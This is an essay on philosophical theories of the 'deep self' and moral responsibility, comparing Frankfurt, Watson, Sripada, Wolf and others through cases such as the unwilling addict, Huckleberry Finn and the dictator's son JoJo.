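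Watson's emphasis on judgement is more helpful with depression, which was a problem for Frankfurt's test of satisfaction. Smith and colleagues quote Michael Stocker's observation that people who are exhausted, apathetic or in despair may see all the good to be gained and yet lack any desire to pursue it. Smith treats this as a failure of the rational connection between judging and wanting. A depressed man who no longer wants to see his friends can still think that friendship is among the best things in his life, and Watson can take that judgement as evidence of the man's own standpoint.

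### Fun that nobody judges best

Twelve years after *Free Agency*, Watson (1987), in *Free Action and Free Will*, conceded that a person can fully embrace an action without judging it best. Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will XII*, quote Watson as saying of such an action that "it may not be thought best but it is fun, or thrilling". For example, a man with two small children might ride a fast motorcycle at weekends even though he thinks that, all things considered, he ought to sell it. He rides with delight, could stop if he chose, and would be sorry to lose his love of riding.

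On the 1975 theory, the rider's motivational system is moving him against his valuational one. Yet he seems nothing like the squash player, who wants to injure his opponent in spite of himself. Watson could count a desire as a person's own whenever they see some good in its object, as the rider does in the thrill. But many unwilling addicts also see some good in the high, so their cravings would count as their own too. Both the rider and the addict act against their rankings of their options, so those rankings don't seem to explain the difference between them. The difference is that the rider is wholly behind what he does, which is close to what Frankfurt was trying to explain.

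### Lewis on valuing as desiring to desire

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), a reprint of his contribution to the 1989 symposium with Smith, David Lewis defines a value roughly as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and he holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Holton notes that Watson's theory would then rejoin Frankfurt's, because a conflict between what someone values and what they desire would be a conflict between a second-order desire and a first-order one. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) similarly uses a person's higher-order desires to explain both which actions are free and what she values.

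The proposal is attractive because it explains valuing without adding a special faculty to a psychology of beliefs and desires, and because it makes the link between valuing and motivation less mysterious. It also fits Lewis's wider view, which he called "subjectivism with bells and whistles". On that view, as *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) outlines it, what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes.

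Lewis's formula needs some adjustment. Holton mentions Jeanette Kennett's example of someone who wants to want strawberries because wanting them would be socially useful. This person doesn't thereby value strawberries, any more than Frankfurt's doctor values the drug he wants to crave. A defender of Lewis could exclude both cases by counting only people who want the desire for its own sake. Lewis's formula is also looser than Frankfurt's, since it requires only a second-order desire, not a second-order volition.

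Even with these repairs, Watson would lose the main thing that set his theory apart, the idea he took from Plato that judgements of value are an independent source of motivation. If valuing is a kind of desiring, the addict's conflict is between desires, and Watson's own question about the authority of second-order desires applies to his values. He would also lose his explanation of why people form second-order desires. The woman who visits her sister wants her desire to go to prevail because she thinks the visit worth making. If thinking it worth making just is wanting to want to go, it can hardly be her reason for wanting to want to go. Lewis's account also makes her valuing an attitude to one of her own desires, although her attention is on her sister.

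### One conflict under both tests

Frankfurt and Watson agree that the unwilling addict's craving is foreign to him and that his wish to refrain is his own. Frankfurt bases this on the addict's second-order volition, meaning that the addict wants his wish to refrain to be the desire that moves him to act. Watson bases it on the addict's judgement that refraining is better, and would reach the same conclusion even if the addict had never thought about his desires. The two tests usually give the same answer, because people who think an action best tend to want to be moved to do it.

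Frankfurt and Watson disagree about the motorcyclist. He has no reservations about being moved by his love of riding, so by Frankfurt's test that love is his own, even though he thinks he ought to sell the motorcycle. By Watson's 1975 test, that judgement shows where he stands, and his desire to ride is opposed to it. Frankfurt's answer about the riding is more believable, as Watson in effect admits in his concession. But if someone asks the motorcyclist whether he should sell, he says yes and means it, and Frankfurt's test does not explain why that answer is also his own.

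## Can the attitude a person rejects be the one that is really theirs?

Frankfurt and Watson both look for what a person endorses, either by wanting a desire to move them or by judging its object good. Critics of this approach often appeal to Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a boy who grew up among slave owners, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he is helping to steal Jim from his owner and decides to turn Jim in. But when two slave hunters question him, he can't bring himself to do it, and he lies to make them go away. He still thinks he should have given Jim up, and he blames his failure on weakness.

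By Watson's 1975 test, Huck's judgement shows where he stands, and his feeling for Jim conflicts with that. Frankfurt's 1971 test gives the same result if Huck wants his sense of duty to be the motive that moves him, as he seems to when he sets off to turn Jim in. On both tests, then, Huck's feeling for Jim has much the same status as the unwilling addict's craving. Most readers think the lie shows what Huck is really like, and they admire him for it.

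Watson could answer that Huck merely recognises a norm, as one might a rule of etiquette, though Huck takes it seriously enough to believe he will go to hell for breaking it. Frankfurt's later idea of volitional necessity suits the case better, since Huck judges that he must do something and finds he cannot. But Frankfurt thought that caring about something includes wanting to go on caring about it, and Huck might have said that night that he would be better off without such feelings.

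Twain's Huck may not be the boy philosophers describe. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its last part, does not support the lessons that Jonathan Bennett and Nomy Arpaly draw from it. Arpaly had already written that her argument did not depend on reading Twain correctly. That seems fair, as long as a boy like the one she describes could exist. Someone might also doubt that Huck deserves praise, on the grounds that he is at most blameless for not knowing that he should help Jim. But that person could still think that the feeling for Jim is Huck's own.

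### The whole self

Philosophers call acting against one's best judgement akrasia, and they call Huck's case inverse akrasia because he does the right thing by failing to do what he thinks best. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) use such cases to argue against theories that locate the real self in reflective reason or higher-order volitions. They propose that praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated into the person's whole personality. An attitude is better integrated the deeper it is and the less it conflicts with the person's other deep attitudes, whether or not the person endorses it.

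Huck's concern for Jim seems well integrated. He enjoys Jim's company, and shortly before the slave hunters appear he humbles himself to apologise for a cruel trick. Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* quotes Arpaly and Schroeder's description of Huck as "a good boy with his heart in the right place". Because integration comes in degrees, Arpaly and Schroeder don't have to treat Huck's belief about slavery as wholly foreign to him. It is connected to his views on property, the law and hell, so it may also be partly his.

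The conflict between the unwilling addict's craving and his love for his daughter counts equally against both, so the whole-self view has to rely on depth to decide which is more his own. If depth were only how much an attitude influences someone's life, a craving that had organised his days for twenty years would be very deep. The view therefore needs a measure of depth that includes more than influence.

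### What makes something a care

In 2016 Chandra Sripada argued that the deep self consists of a person's cares, which he defined by four kinds of disposition. The first kind is motivational. People want what they care about for its own sake. In Sripada's example, Katya wants to catch a bus to get to class, so that she can pass organic chemistry and become a doctor. She wants to be a doctor to relieve people's suffering, and she has no further reason for wanting that.

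Caring also involves a commitment to go on caring. If someone offered Katya a pill that would remove her concern for the sick, she might take it because the work was ruining her health, but part of her would feel the change as a loss. Caring also disposes her to think that relieving suffering is good and that she has reason to do it. Finally, her emotions depend on how things go for what she cares about, so she would worry if a clinic were about to close and be glad when a patient recovered.

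Most desires lack some of these dispositions. Katya wants to catch the bus only as a means to something else. A man may want a lemon ice for no further reason, but he wouldn't mind if a pill made him want a vanilla one instead, and he wouldn't grieve if the shop had run out.

People can be wrong about what they care about, because these dispositions make something a care whether or not the person recognises them. Sripada changes Watson's example of the man with a puritanical upbringing so that he still judges sex sinful even in his calmest moments. Sripada says this man may care about pleasing his family and his church, and mistake that for caring about chastity. His judgement seems to reflect his upbringing more than anything that matters to him, but Watson's requirement that the moment be "cool" does not exclude it.

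Sripada identifies the deep self with cares because he thinks that having the four dispositions towards something is closely tied to its mattering to a person. He adds that nobody could have all four towards something and be alienated from it. This second claim is probably too strong. A woman might love a man who treats her badly, long for his company, see much good in him and feel sick at the thought of no longer loving him, yet also wish she were free of him. It would be hard to deny that the love is her own, but she may well feel alienated from it. The example suggests that Sripada is right about ownership but underestimates how alienated people can be from what they care about.

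### When an action expresses a care

A care can cause an action that doesn't express it. Sripada imagines a father whose son has gone missing in Afghanistan. The father broods about his son until he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His love for his son helps cause him to take the aspirin, but he doesn't take it out of love. On Sripada's account, an action expresses a care only if the care pushes strongly enough towards that action during the mental processes that produce it. The father's headache pushes him towards taking the aspirin, but his love does not.

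These processes need not be deliberate. In another of Sripada's examples, Yuko happens to smile at a stranger, who beams back. She cares about other people's happiness, so this pleases her, and she gets into the habit of smiling at strangers, perhaps without noticing. A film director who cares only about his own success feels jealous when his son wins an award. Her smiling and his jealousy express what they care about, whatever they think of their own behaviour. Huck's lie expresses his care for Jim in the same way.

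People also express how they rank the things they care about. Sripada describes a young father who goes to a dance club instead of his baby daughter's birthday party, which shows that partying matters more to him than she does. This may help explain why the wife of Scanlon's forgetful husband regrets that he needs a routine for remembering her feelings. She may suspect that his spontaneous plans show he ranks her feelings below other things, and that his considered view corrects this ranking but does not remove it.

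Sripada allows that a person's cares can conflict, and he holds that an action expresses the deep self if it expresses any one of them. The motorcyclist cares about riding and presumably about his children, so his riding and his judgement that he ought to sell the motorcycle can both come from his deep self. This view explains the motorcyclist better than Frankfurt's or Watson's test does. It also lets Sripada distinguish weakness of will from compulsion. When a dieter gives in and eats a cake, the action expresses a flaw such as self-indulgence, and flaws involve cares, whereas none of a person's cares supports a truly compulsive action.

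### Relapse

Frankfurt's willing addict cares about getting high, so on Sripada's theory his drug-taking expresses his deep self. Sripada considers the addict responsible for it even though the addict could not have resisted.

The unwilling addict is a harder case for Sripada. Heroin is pleasant and most people care about pleasure, so one of the addict's cares seems to favour taking the drug. Sripada replies that the man cares far more about his health and relationships than about this pleasure, so taking the drug does not express his deep self. But Sripada also describes a woman devoted to her husband who flirts with a colleague out of vanity, and he says her flirting does express her deep self. She presumably ranks her marriage above the colleague's attention. If the addict's priorities prevent his drug use from expressing his care for pleasure, her priorities should also prevent her flirting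 from expressing her vanity. Sripada would do better to say that the craving moves the addict regardless of any pleasure he expects.

That answer does not work for everyone who struggles with addiction. McConnell points out in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* that many people who are trying to recover do care about being high. They want it for its own sake, think well of it, respond to it emotionally and feel a loss at the thought of giving it up. One drug user he quotes told researchers, "I love using; I just don't like the shit that comes with it." Another counted two years on heroin among the best of his life. By Sripada's test, someone like this who relapses is weak-willed and responsible for the relapse. McConnell finds this counterintuitive because these people are miserable and relapse repeatedly, often through several rounds of treatment.

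He suggests that Sripada could reply, for example, by treating cares about addictive drugs as partly inauthentic, since the drugs can cause abnormal surges of dopamine that make people want and value the high disproportionately. But Sripada would then be judging a care partly by its cause, when his theory defines cares by what they do. He would also need to explain why other attachments with striking chemical causes, such as falling in love, are authentic.

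Another reply is that some people care about the high only intermittently, and reject it completely at other times. McConnell suggests that the more stable a care is, the more reason there is to count it as part of the deep self. But this test could easily count against the person who wants to recover, because the love of heroin may be constant while the resolve to quit comes and goes.

McConnell's suggestion that responsibility comes in degrees is more promising. People might be less blameworthy for acting on a care that conflicts with most of what they care about, which would bring Sripada's view close to Arpaly and Schroeder's. Sripada could also use Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. A relapse can show that a person still loves the drug, even if addiction makes it unfair to demand that they resist. That love can be their own even if they are miserable, since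 people can suffer a great deal from things they truly care about.

### A Huck who turns Jim in

Rudy-Hiller argues against theories like Sripada's by reversing Huck's case. His Huck has the same upbringing, belief about slavery and deep concern for Jim, but overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over. Rudy-Hiller calls this "inverse enkrasia", enkrasia being the opposite of akrasia. Huck seems blameworthy, even though handing Jim over goes against his deepest cares and does not express any care about slavery, since he has none. Rudy-Hiller concludes that people can be responsible for actions that do not express their deep selves. He gives two similar cases, in which Sripada's puritan rudely rejects a charming acquaintance's gentle advances, and a generous young admirer of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, scornfully refuses to help a charity because she thinks refusing is the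 Randian thing to do.

A defender of Sripada could say that Huck must care about something that favours turning Jim in, such as respect for property. Rudy-Hiller answers with Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Someone who has kept kosher strictly since childhood may realise that the rules mean nothing to her. The norm guided her behaviour for years although she did not care about it. Rudy-Hiller adds that one can nearly always find some care behind an action. Even a man who drives a getaway car at gunpoint cares about staying alive. If any such care were enough for an action to express the deep self, Sripada could no longer say that coerced or compulsive actions fail to do so.

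The second answer is stronger. It is less obvious that a norm could make Huck betray his friend if he cared about nothing that supported it, not even being good or avoiding hell. Rudy-Hiller admits that the betrayal would express Huck's deep self if Huck ranked property rights above Jim. He also relies on the intuition that this Huck is blameworthy, but had no survey evidence for it. The closest he found was Faraci and Shoemaker's *Huck vs. Jojo*, which concerns reactions to the original Huck.

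Rudy-Hiller thinks blame requires only that Huck acted on reasons that showed too little regard for Jim, even if this was untypical of him, and he recommends that theorists of responsibility stop talking about real selves. His example also raises a doubt about ownership, because this Huck thought about what to do and made a considerable sacrifice to act on his conclusion. It would be strange to tell him that the conclusion was never his. David Shoemaker's theory lets a person's deep self include evaluative judgements as well as cares. Rudy-Hiller objects that if Shoemaker admits only judgements suitably connected to the person's cares, he has the same problem as Sripada, and that if he admits the rest too, he gives up the idea of a deep self. But perhaps a judgement can be someone's own because they reached it and live by it, even if it is not among the things that matter most to them.

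### Minimal approval

Gorman's *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability* takes a middle position between requiring endorsement and doing without it by requiring very little. On this account, an action is attributable to a person when the mental states that produce it help to ensure that, if the person reflected at that moment on the desire moving them, they would probably want to some degree to act on it, for some purpose beyond getting rid of the desire.

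Suppose Theresa is at work and wants to finish an assignment, wants to write thank-you emails to her relatives, and has a sudden urge to slap her boss. She decides to do the assignment but ends up writing the emails. Writing them is attributable to her because she gave them some weight, even though it is not what she most wanted to do. If she slapped her boss, the slap would not be attributable to her, because she would give that urge no weight. None of this requires her to reflect on these desires.

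The condition about purpose addresses people who give in to an urge just to be rid of it. Many people with Tourette syndrome say they choose to tic because the pressure of holding back becomes unbearable. If the tic is a slur, the speaker may want to say it only to relieve the pressure. Gorman contrasts this with someone who enjoys insulting minorities. Similarly, an addict may take a drug because he is sure he will give in eventually and wants to end a painful struggle. This develops Watson's point that the unpleasantness of a desire is only a reason to get rid of it.

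In McConnell's cases, Gorman's test separates the man who relapses because he loves using from the man who relapses only to stop the craving. That seems better than treating all relapses alike, though many people probably relapse for both reasons. The test can also attribute the act to Huck in both versions of his story. The Huck who turns Jim in approves of acting on his sense of duty, and the Huck who lies may give some weight to sparing his friend, even while he thinks it wrong. But if Huck would give his sympathy no weight on reflection, Gorman has to say the lie was not attributable to him. Sripada can still attribute the lie to him, which seems the better result.

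Gorman acknowledges that the account depends on there being facts about what people would approve of if they reflected, and that actions attributable to a person may reveal nothing especially deep about that person. Since even a passing whim can meet its test, the account is more convincing about attributability than about which attitudes are most truly a person's own.

### Do people need to reflect on their own minds?

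Gorman does not require people to reflect, but does require that they be able to have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt's second-order volitions also require people to represent their own desires. The philosopher Nathan Stout draws on research on autism to argue that a deep self cannot depend on such abilities, because theories that require them give the wrong account of autistic people. He cites evidence that autistic people can have marked difficulty with metacognition (thinking about one's own mental states). They are nevertheless responsible for much of what they do, and it reflects on them as persons.

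The evidence does not justify a general claim about autistic people, since studies of metacognition in autism have had mixed results and many autistic people describe their own minds in detail. Frankfurt could also say that people who struggle to describe their second-order volitions may still have them. But the argument requires only that some people have a deep self and little ability to reflect on their own minds. Sripada gives the examples of an autistic man who spends a month reading about dinosaurs, a young child who comforts a crying parent, and a woman with partial dementia who enjoys helping to cook for her family. Frankfurt counted very young children as wantons, but the child's concern for her parent seems to be her own even if she has never considered whether she wants to be moved by it.

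This argument is weaker against Watson than against Frankfurt, because people can judge that something is worth doing without thinking about their desires. The woman helping with dinner may think the meal is worth making well, though she may be unable to weigh it against everything else she could do. Sripada's theory fits her most easily, since she can have all four dispositions without making that comparison.

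### Biased reactions and a belief in equality

The theories disagree about people whose reactions conflict with what they sincerely say. Suppose a manager believes that race should make no difference to how she treats job applicants, and argues for this whenever a colleague disagrees. But she warms more quickly to white applicants, and finds the same answer less convincing when a Black applicant gives it. The bias is foreign to her by Frankfurt's 1971 test, because she wants her belief in fairness to guide her, and by Watson's, because she sees nothing good in favouring white people.

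*The Responsible Self in the Face of Situationist and Automaticity Challenges* describes a related conflict, in which Jack believes in civility but is rude to a colleague when he is under stress. Su, the paper's author, expects Levy would locate Jack's real self in his conscious beliefs. Su instead follows Sripada and attributes the rudeness to how much Jack cares about meeting deadlines. This is plausible for Jack, who would probably admit that deadlines matter to him, but the manager's reactions may not reflect any similar care.

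On Sripada's theory, the answer depends on where her reactions come from. If she cares about her own group keeping its position, or about always feeling at ease with the people she hires, and this care makes white applicants more attractive to her, then the bias expresses her deep self even if she would be horrified to learn of it. If years of hostile news stories have left her with an association, her reaction may be more like a fear of harmless spiders, which Sripada thinks need not express any care. She would presumably be glad to take a pill that removed the reaction. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that the bias is more her own the better integrated it is. A distrust that also affects where she lives and whom she befriends is much more her own than a slight unease that affects nothing else, even though the distrust conflicts with her belief in equality.

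Gorman's (2018) test in *The Minimal Approval View of Attributional-Responsibility* concerns what a person would approve of at the moment of reacting. Gorman discusses David Shoemaker's example of a racist who has prudently resolved never to act on his hatred, but who cheers when he sees a Ku Klux Klan event. Gorman also imagines a man who has never had a racist thought before and never has one again, but who gets caught up in the crowd's excitement and cheers. Gorman considers this man's cheer just as attributable to him, because he approves of it as he cheers. On Sripada's theory, it would express his deep self only if something he cared about, such as belonging to a crowd, had moved him to cheer.

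The manager differs from both men because she does not notice that race is affecting her. If asked during an interview, she would deny wanting to favour the white applicant, but she might say she wanted to favour the applicant who seemed more confident, even though he seemed confident partly because of his race. Gorman accepts that an action can be attributable under one description and not under another, so the manager could be responsible for preferring the confident applicant but not for preferring the white one. That would be too lenient if she had good reason to suspect that race affected her impressions and never checked. Sripada's point about priorities seems right here, because the manager's failure to check may show how little she cares about fairness to the applicants compared with her own convenience.

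## Are people responsible for whatever expresses their deep self?

Frankfurt, Watson and Sripada disagree about which attitudes are most fully a person's own, but they all use ownership to explain responsibility. Susan Wolf, who named deep-self views, says that on these views a person is responsible for an action if their will governs the action and their deep self governs their will. The will is the desire that actually moves them. For Frankfurt in 1971 the deep self consisted of second-order volitions, and for Watson it was the valuational system. For Sripada it consists of cares, and the action only has to express one of them.

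In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) explain why philosophers added the second condition. Thomas Hobbes and other early compatibilists, who thought people could be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, required only the first. But as Watson saw, a kleptomaniac meets that condition because her own will causes her thefts. The second condition excuses her because her desire to steal does not depend on her deep self. It also explains why hypnosis excuses people. A hypnotised man's values and cares did nothing to produce the intention he acts on, so his conduct doesn't show what he values or cares about.

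These excuses depend on how an action actually came about, not on whether the person could have done otherwise. Gorman (2022), in *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, sees this as an advantage. Someone who loves running and then develops a compulsion to run still deserves credit for running if she runs because she loves it, just as Frankfurt's willing addict may be responsible for taking a drug he could not have refused.

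Gorman also thinks deep-self views fit what people report about tics and compulsions. Josh Hanagarne, who has Tourette syndrome, wrote that he saw the syndrome as a parasite and named it Misty. In Gorman's view, such an urge is one of the circumstances a person has to deal with, like a flight of stairs. If someone promises to give $100 to famine relief provided that a man doesn't scratch his itchy elbow, the strength of the itch affects how hard it is for him to resist, but it doesn't reflect on his character.

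Addiction fits this account less neatly than Frankfurt's example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* reviews evidence that addictive desires are rarely irresistible. People with addictions hold off when a police officer is next to them, forgo drugs for modest rewards, and often stay sober for days or weeks. When asked to rate their cravings, they almost never choose the top of the scale. This doesn't refute deep-self views, which never required desires to be irresistible, but it makes the addict's excuse look partial. A man who can wait until the officer leaves has some control over a craving he rejects, and it seems fair to ask why he doesn't use it at other times. The kleptomaniac and the hypnotised man seem to lack both ownership and control, so it is hard to tell from their cases whether a lack of ownership alone would excuse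 anyone.

### JoJo and the sanity condition

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, argues that a person can meet both conditions and still not be responsible. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. His father gives him a special education and lets him watch the daily business of ruling, and JoJo grows up sharing his father's values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he emphatically answers yes.

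JoJo has the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires and the values that Watson does, and he presumably cares about ruling like his father. But Wolf thinks it "dubious at best" that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

JoJo did not create his own deep self, but nobody does, so Wolf looks for a less demanding condition than self-creation and finds it in the criminal law. Under the M'Naghten rule, a defendant counts as sane if he knew what he was doing and knew whether it was right or wrong. Wolf therefore adds a third condition, that the deep self must be sane. She uses the word in a special sense, for the ability to see the world as it is, including what is right and wrong in it. A sane person did not choose her upbringing, but she can notice that some of what it taught her was mistaken, and change. Wolf thinks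 JoJo cannot do this, though he may be perfectly able to run a government and predict what his enemies will do.

With this condition, responsibility no longer depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together. Two dictators might endorse their cruelty equally, although the first could come to see that it is wrong and the second could not. By Frankfurt's or Watson's test, the cruelty is equally each man's own, but Wolf would hold only the first fully responsible. The second could not make up for this inability by endorsing his desires more thoroughly. But Wolf's condition does not cover every case of imposed values. The man to whom a drug dealer gives a wholehearted love of heroin overnight may understand right and wrong as well as he ever did, so if it is unfair to blame him, there must be another reason.

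Wolf also thought that some Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists were not fully responsible, because their societies had given them mistaken values that they could not help having. Whether they could help it is partly a historical question. Michael Slote argues that slavery was so widespread in the ancient world that Greek slave owners could not conceive of an alternative. Michele Moody-Adams replies that ordinary people are capable of cruelty when they have an incentive, and often take care not to learn what would trouble them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each explanation may be true of different cases. If Moody-Adams is right about a particular slave owner, Wolf has no reason to excuse him.

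Other philosophers reject the condition itself. They include Scanlon and Angela Smith, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with the attributionists. Attributionists hold that if an action is attributable to someone, others may blame him for it in the full sense, even if he could not have recognised that it was wrong. JoJo tortures his prisoners because their pain counts for nothing with him, and that is what they resent. Watson argued instead that to blame someone is to make a demand of him, which loses its point if he cannot understand the demand. Both sides can agree that JoJo is cruel and that his orders reflect on him. They disagree about whether anyone can reasonably demand better of him, which in Watson's terms is a question about accountability. The JoJo case is therefore a much stronger objection to deep-self theories of accountability than to deep-self theories of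 attributability.

### How blameworthy do people think JoJo is?

Wolf assumed that her readers would not regard JoJo as responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker had found that their students agreed only after a lot of coaching, and only by imagining JoJo somewhere like an island with no outside communication. So they ran an experiment with students at Bowling Green State University, assigning thirty students to each of three stories. Each student read one story and rated how blameworthy JoJo was for sending people to prison, death or torture chambers, on a scale from 1 (not at all) through 4 (somewhat) to 7 (completely). Faraci and Shoemaker asked about blame because "responsible" can mean several things, including just having caused something.

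The control story described JoJo as a cruel dictator who fully endorsed his way of life, and did not mention his childhood. A second story was close to Wolf's original, but added that the country was entirely cut off from the outside world. It left out her remarks that JoJo's development was not surprising and that his power was "crazy", since these might have influenced the answers. In the third story, JoJo had the same childhood but spent a year in a developed country when he was 21. He learned there that other leaders respect their subjects because they value their subjects' lives, then went home and ruled as his father had.

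The mean rating was 5.8 for the control, 4.77 for the isolated JoJo and 4.93 for the JoJo who had lived abroad. The control's rating differed significantly from the isolated JoJo's (p = .023) but not from that of the JoJo who had lived abroad (p = .072), and the ratings of the two JoJos with the bad childhood did not differ reliably. Half the students who read the control story gave the maximum rating. The most common rating for the isolated JoJo was 6, and everyone thought he was blameworthy to some degree.

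These students did not share Wolf's reaction. But their ratings support a weaker claim, that JoJo's upbringing makes him less blameworthy than someone who endorses the same cruelty without such a history. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected ignorance of moral alternatives to explain any difference. If it did, the year abroad should have raised the ratings. When it did not, they suggested that the students may have doubted that merely encountering other values could overcome such deep ignorance, and may also have thought that JoJo should have known better anyway. They also point out, rightly, that a man who does not know that torture is wrong may still be able to learn it. Wolf could answer that the students thought JoJo was incapable of learning it. The experiment cannot settle this, because the students were not told whether he was capable. Telling them would test Wolf's condition more directly.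 Faraci and Shoemaker also suspect that thirty people per story may have been too few.

They propose that a deep-self theory could explain the ratings if ownership came in degrees, so that the harder it was for someone to recognise that an action was wrong, the less attributable it is to him. But ownership seems to be the wrong thing to adjust, because all three stories state that JoJo's way of life "reflects his deepest values and ideals". If the students believed this, the cruelty was equally his own in every story, and something other than ownership lowered the ratings.

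### Responsibility for having a deep self

Zhang, in *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, agrees with Wolf that JoJo's history matters, but tries to account for it within a deep-self theory. Zhang argues that people can be blameworthy for a wrong that doesn't express their deep self, but only if they have a deep self for which they are responsible. In Zhang's example, a woman with a stomach ulcer resolves to avoid spicy food and then, out of weakness of will, puts too much red pepper in her dinner. She is responsible for this even though it goes against her deep self's concern for her health. The example counts against theories on which responsible actions must follow from a person's settled values. It is less effective against Sripada (2016), who designed his theory to cover weak-willed actions and could say that she also cares about the pleasure of eating.

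Zhang also holds that people are responsible for their deep selves only if they have at some point had an unimpeded opportunity to develop and exercise an ability to aspire, which means taking steps towards acquiring values they do not yet have. They need not have taken that opportunity. On this view, someone who absorbed her values without thinking, and had every chance to reconsider them but never bothered, is responsible for her deep self.

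To show what difference this makes, Zhang imagines JoJo as one of triplets who all went through the same indoctrination and all do evil that expresses their deep selves. JoJo can question his values, but he rarely encounters other values and lacks the knowledge to recognise them as values when he does. His brother Momo regularly works with people from different backgrounds, but the indoctrination kept him from developing the ability to question anything, so he does his work without reflection. Their sister Dodo does the same work as Momo and notices that other people's values conflict with hers, but she never thinks further about it. Zhang considers Dodo blameworthy, but thinks that JoJo's and Momo's histories undermine their blameworthiness.

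Dodo does not appreciate that her cruelty is wrong, so Zhang proposes a weak reading of Wolf's sanity condition, which requires only that a person be able to realise that there is a difference between right and wrong. Wolf may not need this reading. She required only the ability to appreciate that an act is wrong, and Dodo might well be able to see that torture is wrong if she ever thought about it. The triplets do help explain why the experiment was inconclusive. A JoJo who has lived abroad might be like Dodo or like Momo, and the students may have imagined someone like Momo.

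One problem for Zhang's theory is that people can only shape their deep selves using values they already have, and they may not be responsible for those values. Zhang replies that some self-shaping, including the passive kind, comes before responsible agency and helps to produce it, but leaves the details for later work. The opportunity Zhang requires also seems too extensive, since it includes a stable and healthy home, education, affordable health care and a just society. Taken literally, this requirement would undermine the blameworthiness of almost everyone who grew up poor under a bad government, and many of them would find that insulting. Zhang does allow that blame can come in degrees, and the theory is more plausible if a deprived childhood only reduces blame.

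### Blame for what someone did

Zhang still requires a responsible person to have a deep self in the background. Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that blame is often a response to what someone did, even if it reveals nothing important about them. A waiter who is always painstakingly polite snaps at some diners after a long day. The diners may wrongly think they have seen the real man, but still be right to resent how he treated them. Bill, a college student, drinks himself close to alcohol poisoning and launches into a racist and sexist rant in his friends' apartment. His friends might accept that he endorses none of it, but it would still be fitting for them to feel hurt and for him to feel ashamed.

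Both cases can be explained fairly easily in other ways. Reis-Dennis admits that theories based on the quality of a person's will can explain the waiter's case, since the waiter did briefly treat the diners with contempt. Bill presumably chose to drink, and many philosophers would trace his responsibility for the rant to that choice.

Reis-Dennis's example of Johnny is more difficult. Johnny has agreed to meet his friend Camila at a bus stop. She calls in the morning to say that she is taking an earlier bus because snow is forecast. Johnny then hears that a relative has had a medical emergency, spends the day talking to his family, and forgets about the change. The snow that might have reminded him never comes, and Camila is left waiting in the cold. Johnny may care about her a great deal, and he was right to be preoccupied with his relative. In another version, a coworker sends him a mildly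 amusing video, and he loses track of time watching one after another. Reis-Dennis thinks that even this lapse might reveal nothing significant about what Johnny values. Camila can still be angry with him, and he owes her an apology. Reis-Dennis adds that insisting the lapse must show indifference to Camila risks misjudging Johnny's character for the sake of a theory.

A deep-self theorist could draw on psychology to reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Randy, who forgets to buy bourbon on his way to work because he is thinking about a philosophy paper. On a leading model of attention, the mind continually estimates how valuable it would be to attend to different things, given the person's own aims. Sripada (2025), in *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, points out that if Randy's estimate was accurate, he presumably cares much more about philosophy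 than about keeping promises, so his forgetting reflects what he cares about. But the estimate may have been wrong by his own standards, in which case he forgot something that mattered more to him at that moment than the paper did. On this model, then, forgetting can express a person's priorities, but lapses like the one Reis-Dennis describes are also possible.

Another reply is that people can owe an apology without being to blame. Reis-Dennis answers that Johnny is at fault, unlike a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody made Johnny forget, and he broke his promise. But Johnny would not be to blame if someone had slashed his tyres, and Reis-Dennis concedes that distinguishing blameworthy lapses from such misfortunes would take a new theory of responsibility. He is most convincing about the kind of anger that a sincere apology would end. Camila would need some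 evidence about what Johnny cares about to think less of him as a friend. Even the milder anger is a problem for Watson, who held that accountability blame is a response to faults already attributable to the person, because Johnny seems to be accountable for something that does not reflect on him in that way.

Reis-Dennis also doubts that, when the deep self is involved, blame follows it closely. He imagines two men who regularly steal restaurant customers' credit card numbers. One has no qualms, while the other is struck each time by the hardship he is about to cause but goes ahead. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the first man should be more blameworthy, because nothing in his personality conflicts with the theft. Reis-Dennis agrees that the first is probably the worse man, but thinks the second man's thefts may deserve a harsher response, since he faced what he was doing and did it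 anyway.

### When a desire is one's own

If Wolf is right about JoJo, people are not always fully responsible for actions that express their deep selves, and if Reis-Dennis is right about Johnny, they can be responsible for actions that do not. If so, knowing that a desire is someone's own does not settle how others should respond to it. JoJo's desire to torture his subjects is his own by every test, but this gives others no reason to let him act on it. They would be right to stop him, even before deciding how much to blame him.

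Other desires are a person's own but give no grounds for blame, because there is nothing wrong with them. Gorman discusses Arpaly's example of Lynn, who discovers that she is a lesbian and would much rather not be moved by her desires for women. Arpaly observes that Lynn's favourite professor would probably tell her to accept who she is, whereas she would conclude from the philosophical literature that the desires are not truly hers. Gorman replies that "deep self" has two meanings. It can refer to the attitudes that have the authority to speak for a person when she acts, which matter to responsibility, or to her most authentic longings, which may include repressed ones. Lynn's desires can be authentically hers even if an act she in no way approved of would not be attributable to her. A friend who is sure that the desires are Lynn's own has no reason to blame her for them, but would still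 have to ask what she wants to do about them before encouraging her to act on them.

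## Which side of a person do people call the true self?

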